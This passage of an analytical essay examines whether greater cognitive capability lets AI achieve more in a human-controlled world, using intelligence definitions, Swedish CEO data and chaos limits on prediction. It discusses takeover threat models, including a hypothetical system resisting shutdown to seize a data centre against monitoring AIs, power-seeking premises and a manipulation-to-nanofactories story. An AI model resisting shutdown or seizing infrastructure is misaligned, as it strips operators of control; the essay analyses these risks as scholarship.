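# Does greater cognitive capability let AI systems achieve more in a world whose infrastructure people control?

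## What is being claimed: capability, goal achievement and power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform most people at some kinds of thinking, and several companies are trying to build systems that outperform everyone at nearly all of them. Writers disagree about how much such a system could get done. It would have to act by sending instructions to computers, spending money, running machines or asking people for things, and people built and still run almost all of the infrastructure it would use. Some writers think a large enough lead in thinking would make up for this dependence, while others think the dependence matters more. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "intelligence" to mean different things.

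In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts an objection to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. When he gave that definition in conversation, the other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. By the same reasoning, the essay's subtitle names Stalin as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel grants that such men are competent and clever, but they are not what anyone pictures when talking about superintelligent AI.

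The definition of intelligence determines whether there is anything to investigate. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a more intelligent AI system achieves more by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Finding out whether a particular system was intelligent in this sense would already require knowing what it could achieve. But if intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and planning, we need evidence to tell whether it brings results, and the answer might differ between writing software, winning elections and fighting wars.

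### Intelligence as results and intelligence as thinking

The best-known definition by results comes from two computer scientists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions that psychologists and others had proposed and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Their formal version is

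$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The letter $\mu$ stands for one environment, meaning a rule that fixes how likely each observation and reward is after any sequence of actions; the goal is implicit in the rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and every extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

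Suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 4 and 10 bits, which give them weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1024. A specialist that scores 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others totals about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that scores 0.5 in the two simpler environments and 0 in the most complex one totals about 0.094, which is 96 times as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which they rank below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

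The puzzle about politicians does not quite refute this definition, because the value $V$ is an expectation, which Legg and Hutter distinguish from what actually happens. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player answers yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and live, but yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. In the formula, a president's office, budget and army also belong to the environment, not to the agent. Comparing Stalin with someone else on this measure would therefore mean putting both of them in Stalin's position and in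 a great many others.

The formula therefore does not guarantee that a more intelligent system achieves more in any particular environment. An agent can have a higher total than another and still score lower in one environment, as the trivial learning program does at chess. The actual world, with its courts, banks and power stations, is one very complex environment, so its weight in the sum is tiny. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that $K$ can only be approximated.

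In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defines a superintelligence as a mind whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of humans in nearly every field that matters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith explicitly separates intelligence from achievement. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, not better at "achieving objectives". This separation is useful for testing whether greater cognitive capability helps a system achieve more. Cognitive capability here means how well a system performs tasks of reasoning, learning, prediction, planning and problem solving, regardless of what it can do in the world. Goal achievement means how far an agent brings about the outcomes it aims at in the world.

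### Where power comes in

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, would drop the word "intelligence" from the debate. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they wrote that the property that matters for AI's effects is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into capability and power to rebut the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, restated in September 2025 that a long causal chain runs from capability to effects on society, and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

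Power in this sense depends on resources and access as well as capability. It also differs from goal achievement. A hermit who wants only quiet gets it with hardly any power, and even a very powerful government can fail to achieve its main goal. Infrastructure is the set of physical, institutional and technological systems that people build and run, and through which actions take effect.

A finer breakdown appears in a study of how AI might contribute to a global catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a system's effective power as

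$$P_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

with $\mathbf{c}$ for the relevant cognitive capabilities, $a$ for autonomy, $r$ for access to resources, $d$ for delegated authority (the right to act or decide that people or institutions have given the system), $k$ for coordination with other systems and organisations, and $\eta$ for the surroundings, including whatever controls people have put in place. They do not propose a form for $F$, so nobody can calculate anything with it. It is a list of what to ask about.

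The most important distinction on that list for current AI is between capability and agency. Agency means choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as a property of the whole deployment. The same model, with the same capability, can answer single questions in one product and repeatedly plan, act and check results in another, where the surrounding software supplies tools and memory. They also point out that a model without any tools may still have large effects if people act on its answers, and that a fairly limited system can too if it is widely used or holds a critical position.

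### Can one system be more capable than another?

All this assumes that it makes sense to call an AI system more capable than people. The $\mathbf{c}$ in the expression above is a list of abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no one can reduce such a list to a single number without being arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are very many possible goals and environments, and there is no correct way to sort and weight them. If one scoring scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it quite a different score.

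Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be what they call "strange intelligence": superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and liable within a single domain to combine insight with errors that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which label pictures reliably across a huge range of conditions but can go badly wrong when someone alters a picture in ways invisible to the human eye. They don't think these errors show that the programs lack intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They warn against judging an AI's broad ability by a bizarre failure at one task or a brilliant score on one test.

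Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that nobody can measure intelligence on a one-dimensional scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast progress, responds by borrowing from a mock-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others on why no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one compares height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The group applies the same reasoning to intelligence, saying that whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein may have no answer, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

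This seems right, within limits. If one system does at least as well as another at every task that matters, and better at some, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted. Carlsmith similarly notes that many things make a house good to live in, yet one can still prefer a mansion to a shack. But the comparison with jumbo jets does not answer the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, that capability is the wrong thing to measure, even if it can be measured. It also settles only one-sided comparisons. When a system is far ahead in some abilities and behind in others, its profile can matter more than its average. Suppose a plan needs four different abilities, all of which must work, and each succeeds or fails independently. A person who manages each part with probability 0.75 completes the plan about 32% of the time. A system that manages three parts with probability 0.99 and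 the fourth with probability 0.2 has a higher average, 0.79, but completes the plan only about 19% of the time.

### The standard argument

Carlsmith's case for expecting capable AI to become powerful starts from the human record. Humans deliberately control their surroundings to a degree that no other species approaches; he mentions Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine. Something about human minds seems central to this control, in combination with inherited culture and technology. Human cognition is nowhere near a hard limit, since the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer clocks reach about two billion cycles a second. So it is very likely that artificial systems could plan, learn and solve problems much better than people can. If thinking gave humans their control, systems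 that think much better could gain more of it, including control over humans.

One popular form of this reasoning is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith himself calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans also have some say in how they build AI and how much power they give it, whereas chimpanzees had no say in human evolution.

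His full argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it and all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which grant significant power, that make and execute plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
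3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

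He put the probability of the whole chain at roughly 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Most of the premises concern incentives and the objectives that systems end up with. Premise 5 is about the step from capability to power. That step also appears in premise 1, where he selects tasks because doing them at an advanced level "grant[s] significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Bostrom's book similarly lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (a system's ability to improve its own intelligence), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

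Both lists are reasonable guides to where thinking might help most, but they do not show that it would help an AI system as it helps people. Military strategy gives power to a general who has an army, and persuasion gives power to someone an audience is prepared to trust. Several of Bostrom's items name a success as well as a skill. Success at hacking, for example, depends on the defences as well as on the hacker. Narayanan and Kapoor locate their disagreement at this point, in a figure with two causal chains from rising capability to loss of control. According to dkalish's description of the figure in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the view they reject is that a more capable model is more or less a more powerful one. On their own view, the step from capability to power needs a separate argument, and institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether it happens.

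### Three claims of different strength

The claim that greater capability lets AI achieve more can mean at least three things, and good evidence for one may not support another at all.

The weak claim is that, with resources and access held fixed, more cognitive capability raises goal achievement. If two versions of a model have the same budget, software permissions and week in which to cut a haulage firm's fuel bill, the more capable version will cut it further. In the expression for effective power, only $\mathbf{c}$ changes. There are exceptions. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the agent always receives the maximum reward, whatever it does. In many tasks, more capability can help only a little, because the best human performance is already close to the best possible. The gap between the two is called the headroom.

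The middle claim is that an AI system more capable than people would achieve more than people who have the same access but no AI. If so, an investment firm run by such a system would achieve more than a firm with the same capital, data and licences whose human managers have only ordinary software.

According to the strong claim, such a system would prevail over opponents who also use AI and who control the infrastructure at the start. For example, an operator might decide to shut down a system, which then tries to keep running and take over the data centre. The operator controls the passwords and the power supply, and has other AI systems watching for such attempts.

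Evidence for the weak claim indicates the direction of an effect but little about its size. A new model may beat its predecessor at every budget and still do worse than a competent person, perhaps because it lacks one ability despite being strong in others. The phrase "the same access" also raises a difficulty. People bring to their work bodies, legal standing and acquaintances who will take their calls, and a test that gives an AI system equal access has supplied substitutes for all of these. Such a test compares thinking fairly, but it does not show whether anyone would supply those substitutes outside the test.

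The strong claim differs from the middle one in that the opponents adapt to what the system does, have AI of their own, and hold most of the assets at the start. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability includes the mastery of tools such as AI, so progress in AI can raise the capability of both sides. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of winning is its capability times its resources, divided by the total for both sides. A system with a capability of 10 wins 91% of the time against unaided people with a capability of 1 and equal resources. If AI raises the people's capability to 5 and they have a hundred times the system's resources, the system wins about 2% of the time. If the system's capability then rises to 10,000, it wins 95% of the time. The numbers and formula are invented, but they show that the dispute over the strong claim is about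 how large the capability gap can become once people have AI too, and at what rate capability makes up for a lack of resources. A system's victory over unaided people with equal resources gives no evidence about either question.

Evidence against the strong claim is not evidence against the weaker claims either. A system that its operators could always switch off might still run a company better than any human board could. The strong claim also differs slightly from Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns the combined effect of many systems and a permanent outcome, whereas a system could win one contest and lose the next. People could also lose control without a contest in which they start with the advantage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route, in which institutions hand over one function after another until they can no longer work without the systems they nominally supervise.

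To achieve a goal, an AI system has to predict the effects of its actions well enough, and far enough ahead, to choose between them. It has to complete a long series of steps without a failure it cannot repair. Most goals also require machines, materials, energy and time, and most require people who agree to help. Nearly everything the system does passes through computer systems, and somebody grants its access to them and can withdraw it. If other people want a different outcome, the system also has to overcome their opposition and that of the AI they use.

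## What human intelligence brings to individuals, groups and the species

Nobody has yet observed an AI system that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking pursuing a goal in the world, so the main evidence on what intelligence brings comes from people. Researchers can compare the lives of people with higher and lower scores on cognitive tests, societies with one another, and humans with other apes.

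### Individuals

The most complete data on individuals come from Sweden, where for decades the army tested almost every man at age 18. Its cognitive test covers reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and gives a score from 1 to 9. The average is about 5, and each point is half a standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 84% of people score below one standard deviation above the average, and 99.9% score below three.

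Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes A Politician?*, used data on the competence and social background of the entire Swedish population to study every municipal politician and national legislator. Two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, took these averages for men from that study:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
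|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors outscore the heads of the largest firms but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman think this is because the two groups make different kinds of decisions. A doctor or an engineer solves problems whose results other people can judge fairly soon, while a leader plans over years, and they argue that events so far ahead are too unpredictable for extra analysis to help much. If processing information quickly were the key to leading companies and countries, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, at about +3 standard deviations. The leaders in the table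 score far below that. Barak and Edelman find it hard to believe that firms that pay so much for the job are choosing badly and would do better with cleverer chief executives.

But a simpler explanation for the doctors' lead is that medical schools admit students largely on marks and tests, so every doctor has passed a cognitive filter that mayors don't have to pass. Leaders could also have low scores even if cognitive skill is useful to them. A chief executive needs persistence, confidence, social skill, a desire for the job and a good deal of luck, and hardly anyone is exceptional in all of these. A process that rewards cognitive ability at every level, along with these other things, will therefore mostly pick people who are fairly clever and also strong in several other respects.

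The correlation between cognitive scores and success is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other exactly. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, collected the results of meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. His own meta-analysis, of studies that followed people over time, found correlations of 0.20 with income (31 studies, 58,758 people), 0.43 with occupational status and 0.56 with education. Other researchers' meta-analyses found correlations of 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group and 0.07 with success in negotiation, though the last figure comes from five studies with 862 people.

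Take 0.25 as the correlation $r$ between cognitive score and success, and suppose that the two together follow the standard two-variable bell curve. The most successful 1 in 1,000 people then average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in success, and their average cognitive score is

$$r \times 3.37 = 0.25 \times 3.37 \approx 0.84$$

That is almost exactly the score of the chief executives of large Swedish firms. Yet in this model each extra standard deviation of cognitive score adds the same quarter of a standard deviation to expected success, however high the score already is. Someone at +3 is about 11 times as likely as an average person to end up in the top 1 in 1,000. Such people still make up only about 1.3% of the top group because they are so rare. For leaders to average +3, as Barak and Edelman's test requires, the correlation between cognitive score and success would have to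 be about 0.89, which would leave hardly any room for other traits or luck.

The close match depends partly on which figures were chosen. A correlation for leading a group may not hold for leading a company, and chief executives are not simply the most successful people in a country. The leaders' scores are consistent with ability helping steadily all the way up, but also with it no longer helping somewhere above +2.

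A larger study supports the idea that chief executives are selected on several traits. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the army's records on 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company registers for 2004 to 2010, and found about 26,000 chief executives among them. The records included the cognitive test, height and a rating that army psychologists gave after an interview, which rose with persistence, emotional stability, initiative and readiness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about 1.3 billion dollars), ranked above 83% of men on the cognitive test, 92% on the psychologists' rating and 74% in height. He ranked above 95% on a combination of the three, weighted by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive. The weights were 58% for the psychologists' rating, 31% for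 the cognitive score and 12% for height. A centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points in the choice of chief executives.

Their figures imply that there were roughly 145 such large-company heads, about one man in 9,000. Repeating the calculation above for the top 1 in 9,000 gives an average cognitive score of about +0.99, close to the +0.95 of a man ahead of 83% of the population. Adams and colleagues also report that 17% of large-company heads came from the top 4% on the cognitive test, so these men were more than four times as common among large-company heads as in the population. But good scores were far from enough to get the job. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company head, and for each large-company head, over a hundred men with better combinations held lower management jobs. The three traits together accounted for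 only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-company heads, who earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population.

### The dispute about top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. We might expect this pattern if ability stopped helping at some level. Among prestigious occupations such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament, differences in prestige were also unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). The University of Amsterdam (2023) gave luck and the social environment a person is born into as likely explanations,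 and cautioned that the data covered only cognitive skills, Sweden and men.

The economist Marko Terviö then looked for the same plateau in Finland, which also tested its conscripts, and did not find it. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, had test scores for 476,000 men, 80% of all native-born Finnish men born between 1962 and 1979, and compared the scores with earnings at ages 35 to 45, mostly for the men born up to 1974. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar. Above that point, the Swedish curve flattens while the Finnish one gets steeper. In the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible score, whereas in Sweden the share with the highest score falls steeply among the top 3%. The Finnish wage records blur differences within the top 1%, but that would tend to flatten the curve, so it can't explain the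 steepening. Terviö calls the cause of the difference between the two countries a mystery, and his paper is a first draft marked "very preliminary".

Even a real plateau would be weak evidence that ability stops helping. If the very highest incomes come mostly from rare luck, lucky people will lower the average score at the top, even though a higher score still improves anyone's prospects. A better way to test the weak claim, that more capability raises achievement with everything else fixed, is to sort people by ability and compare their earnings. Terviö also did this and found that average earnings rose with test scores across the whole range, and rose faster among the highest scorers.

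None of these studies held everything else fixed, however. Strenze distinguishes three explanations of why test scores go with success. Able people may do better because they solve problems better, children of educated and prosperous parents may do better both in tests and in life, or schools and employers may hand out places based on the scores themselves. He finds support for the first two together, since cognitive scores still predict success after researchers allow for parents' education, occupation and income, and family background still predicts it after they allow for scores. Few studies have tested the third directly. Income is also a poor measure of whether people achieve their goals, since a Swedish doctor who earns 640,000 kronor may have achieved exactly what they wanted by becoming a doctor.

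### Beyond the human range

We can infer little from these results about a system far more capable than any person. The highest score on the Swedish test goes to everyone above about +1.75 standard deviations, so it cannot distinguish a bright engineer from a once-in-a-generation mathematician. Standard deviations also measure how rare a score is among people. A score of +10 would be rarer than one person in $10^{23}$, and nobody knows what a mind with that score could do, or whether such a score means anything.

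If we extend the line anyway, a correlation of 0.25 would put a person who is 10 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, and average in everything else, about 2.5 standard deviations above average in success. That is in the top 1% but below the typical member of the top 1 in 1,000. But the line might not stay straight. It could flatten where there is little room for improvement, or steepen if greater ability opened up courses of action that no person can take, such as designing a drug without years of trial and error. An AI system also wouldn't be average by human standards in everything else. For example, it might be far more persistent than any chief executive but have no acquaintances.

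The evidence on individuals fits the weak claim fairly well and undermines one argument against it, but it supports the strong claim much less. Among people, who all start with bodies, rights and a place in society, differences in cognitive ability explain about 4% of the variance in income (the square of a 0.20 correlation).

### Groups

Individual incomes may understate what intelligence does, since much of the benefit of one person's good thinking goes to other people. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test score matters far more to people's prosperity than their own scores do. In his view, people in higher-scoring societies save and cooperate more, and they can organise work that fails if a few participants make mistakes, such as making semiconductors.

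The stronger correlation between nations could arise without any such spillover, because averaging cancels out individual luck. Suppose each person's income, in standard deviations, equals 0.2 times their test score plus a random amount, and people do not affect one another's incomes. The correlation between individuals is then about 0.2. If people are then sorted into groups of 10,000 whose average scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, the random amounts nearly cancel within each group, and the correlation between the groups' average scores and average incomes is about 0.99. The same difference in scores still goes with the same difference in income, whether between individuals or between groups. Jones's case therefore also requires that a given difference in scores go with a larger difference in income between nations than between people in the same nation.

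That claim has two weaknesses, and the first is the data. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published the best-known collection of national scores in 2002, had test results for fewer than half of the countries they covered and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries' scores. Some of the results came from small, unrepresentative groups. In 2010, the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues reviewed the African studies and estimated an average of about 80 for countries south of the Sahara, compared with Lynn's estimate of below 70.

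The other weakness is that prosperity may raise test scores at least as much as it results from them, since richer countries have better schools, food and health care, all of which can raise scores. Scores also change too fast to be a fixed property of a nation. Terviö reports that Finnish conscripts born in 1962 averaged 5.05 on the army's nine-point scale, and that the average had risen to 5.87 by the time the army reset the scale in 1996. That is a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations over roughly 13 years of births.

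How much a society gains from its able people also depends on the work it lets them do. Strenze argues that economies should grow faster when people hold positions that match their abilities, and a country that keeps its best engineers out of engineering wastes their talent, whatever its average intelligence score. Much the same would apply to a company that employed thousands of AI systems. Together they might produce far more than any one of them could alone, but how much more would depend on how the company divided the work and which decisions it left to them.

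### The species

Carlsmith's argument starts from the largest difference in the record, the one between humans and other animals. Comparing people with chimpanzees has one advantage over the Swedish data, because the gap is much greater than any between two people. But people also learn more from one another than chimpanzees do, and that may matter more than how well each person reasons.

Barak and Edelman think the human talent for passing on knowledge probably matters more than the gap in intelligence between an individual human and a chimpanzee. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he came later and could build on more predecessors, not necessarily because he was cleverer. They estimate that economic output has grown by a factor of 10,000 since the Scientific Revolution, though they doubt how much such comparisons mean. Over the same period, the distances people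 can measure have grown a trillion times greater. People made both advances with brains no better than those of hunter-gatherers.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues at length for the importance of accumulated culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people prepared in several steps to make it safe to eat. They pounded it into flour but skipped the steps that remove most of a harmful enzyme, and they wasted away while eating it. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but lacked a method that people had built up over generations, probably without anyone knowing why each step mattered.

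This is good evidence that a clever person without the right culture can be helpless. But cognitive capability could still explain much of human dominance, because absorbing a culture takes a particular kind of mind. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, have picked up very little of either. Cognitive capability as defined here includes learning, so culture and intelligence are not really rival explanations. Humans may be only somewhat better than other animals at solving a new problem alone, and owe their position to being much better at learning from others.

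The steady progress people made with brains that hardly changed is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that knowledge can grow enormously without better brains, but not how much better brains would have added. A population of Newtons might have reached modern physics centuries earlier. Barak and Edelman offer a theoretical reason for thinking that individual brains stopped being the limit once humans had language. In computer science, machines above a low threshold of complexity can all carry out the same computations if they have enough memory and time, and beyond this threshold the resources of the whole system set the limit. But this equivalence ignores how long a computation takes, and a machine that solves a problem in a day is more useful than one that needs a century.

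### Copies and shared knowledge

Unlike the lone explorer in Henrich's example, AI systems start with much of human culture already absorbed, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and that a future system would train on about a trillion. They equate this with 5 million years of a worker's reading, though their own figures give about 500,000. A person needs some twenty years to learn a profession and cannot pass on everything they learned to someone else. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and every copy starts with everything the model learned.

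If the spread of knowledge explains human dominance, AI systems have more of that advantage than a comparison of individual intelligence would suggest. But they may not pass on everything equally well. A discovery one copy makes while working reaches the others only if it writes the discovery down where they can read it, or if developers train a new version on it. Identical copies also share blind spots, so a thousand of them checking one another's work may miss an error that a few people with different backgrounds would catch.

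The analogy with chimpanzees also fails because people can read what AI systems write and use what they invent, whereas chimpanzees gained nothing from human libraries. Barak and Edelman emphasise that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Humanity needed thousands of years and several scientific revolutions to arrive at quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. If people can learn most of what AI systems discover in the same way, those discoveries will add to human culture, and people, who already own the laboratories and factories, will share in the resulting power.

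Some of an AI system's knowledge may be like the play of a strong chess program. Barak and Edelman observe that a program can give up its queen for reasons that consist of an enormous tree of moves and replies. There may be no shorter explanation. People could not acquire that sort of knowledge by studying it. They could only judge the system by its past results and decide whether to follow its advice.

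## How far better thinking improves prediction

An agent choosing between two actions has to compare what each would probably lead to. A haulage manager who reroutes lorries to save fuel is predicting traffic, and a government that raises a tax is predicting how people will respond to it. An AI system that predicts better than people can therefore choose better, even with the same actions available. How much better depends on how much room there is to improve on human performance. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that this room can be small either because people already do a task almost perfectly or because the task is too hard for any intelligence to do well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives noughts and crosses as an easy task and pinball as an impossible one. Chess lies between them. Computers have beaten the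 world's best players since 1997, so people are clearly far from the best possible play.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Pinball is hard to predict because it is chaotic, which means that small errors in what the forecaster knows grow exponentially. If the error at the start is $\delta$, then after a time $t$ it is roughly $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth (mathematicians call it the Lyapunov exponent). Let $\Delta$ be the error at which the forecast stops being useful. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

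$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

This $t$ is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. (It is unrelated to the "time horizon" of AI agents, which measures how long a task they can complete.) A forecaster can reduce $\delta$ by measuring and calculating more accurately. But because $\delta$ is inside a logarithm, each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ adds the same amount of time, $\ln(10)/\lambda$. The growth rate $\lambda$ is a property of the system, so thinking harder does not change it.

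Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how fast a small error grows on an idealised table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between disks is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points separated by an angle of at least $d/R$, and they bounce off in directions that differ by twice that angle. When they reach the next disk, they are at least $2Ld/R = 5d$ apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. That turns an error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, into one of at least 2.4 cm, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk may miss it completely.

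Counting time in bounces makes $\lambda$ equal to $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. With $\Delta$ set to the 2 cm radius of a disk, the formula gives these horizons:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.00001 mm | 9.0 |
| Width of an atom (0.0000001 mm) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely, as in the second row compared with the first, extends the prediction by about four bounces. Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision. That limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow an error of roughly $10^{-17}$ metres, a ten-millionth of the width of an atom. Even with that precision, the prediction would extend to only about 22 bounces.

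The atmosphere is the best-known chaotic system that people care about. Heninger and Johnson report that weather simulations have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about 10 days do worse than a guess based on the local climate. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days. For markets, elections and wars, nobody has measured a comparable growth rate, or even shown that the formula applies. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but notes that this is hard to prove for such complicated systems.

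### Planning around the unpredictable

A prediction horizon prevents an agent from achieving something only if its plan depends on events beyond the horizon. Heninger observes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Planners can often avoid relying on unpredictable events too. A shop can decide how many umbrellas to stock for the spring without knowing whether it will rain on 14 March, because average rainfall is much easier to predict than the weather on a given day. But this does not always work, because the averages themselves shift unpredictably in some chaotic systems that Heninger and Johnson describe.

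Some stories about superintelligent AI depend on impossible predictions. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no person could follow, ending in the construction of deadly nanofactories. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous, because somewhere a chaotic process would make the next step unpredictable to any intelligence. But a capable system would presumably know this and look for a plan with fewer unpredictable steps, such as paying a construction company to build the factory.

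An agent can also replace prediction with control. Someone who could nudge the pinball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. They could keep the error below a millimetre indefinitely by correcting the ball's path to within a fifth of a millimetre each time. Engineers can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright by rapidly vibrating its pivot. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, though steering it would require daily adjustments as new errors grew. Control therefore requires continuing access, so an AI system that can act only once, or whose operators may withdraw its permissions halfway through, has to rely more on prediction.

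These replies also bear on Barak and Edelman's argument about leaders, which rests on the claim that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one predicts. A sophisticated model can predict the near future much better than a simple one, but the errors of both grow with distance until the sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of forecasting skill, who advises concentrating on moderately difficult questions. Simple rules work nearly as well as elaborate methods on easy questions, and even elaborate statistics do no better than chance on the hardest ones.

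AI Impacts accepts part of this argument but would revise it. The difficulty of a forecast depends on how chaotic the system is as well as how many years ahead it is. The best rules of thumb may also be very hard to find, so forecasting as well as possible may take no less skill at long range, even if each extra bit of skill helps less. A smaller advantage can still be useful. A company's ten-year strategy is partly a forecast about the 2030s, but managers also revise it every few months, and an AI system that made each revision slightly better could gain a good deal over ten years without predicting anything far ahead.

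### How close people already are to the limit

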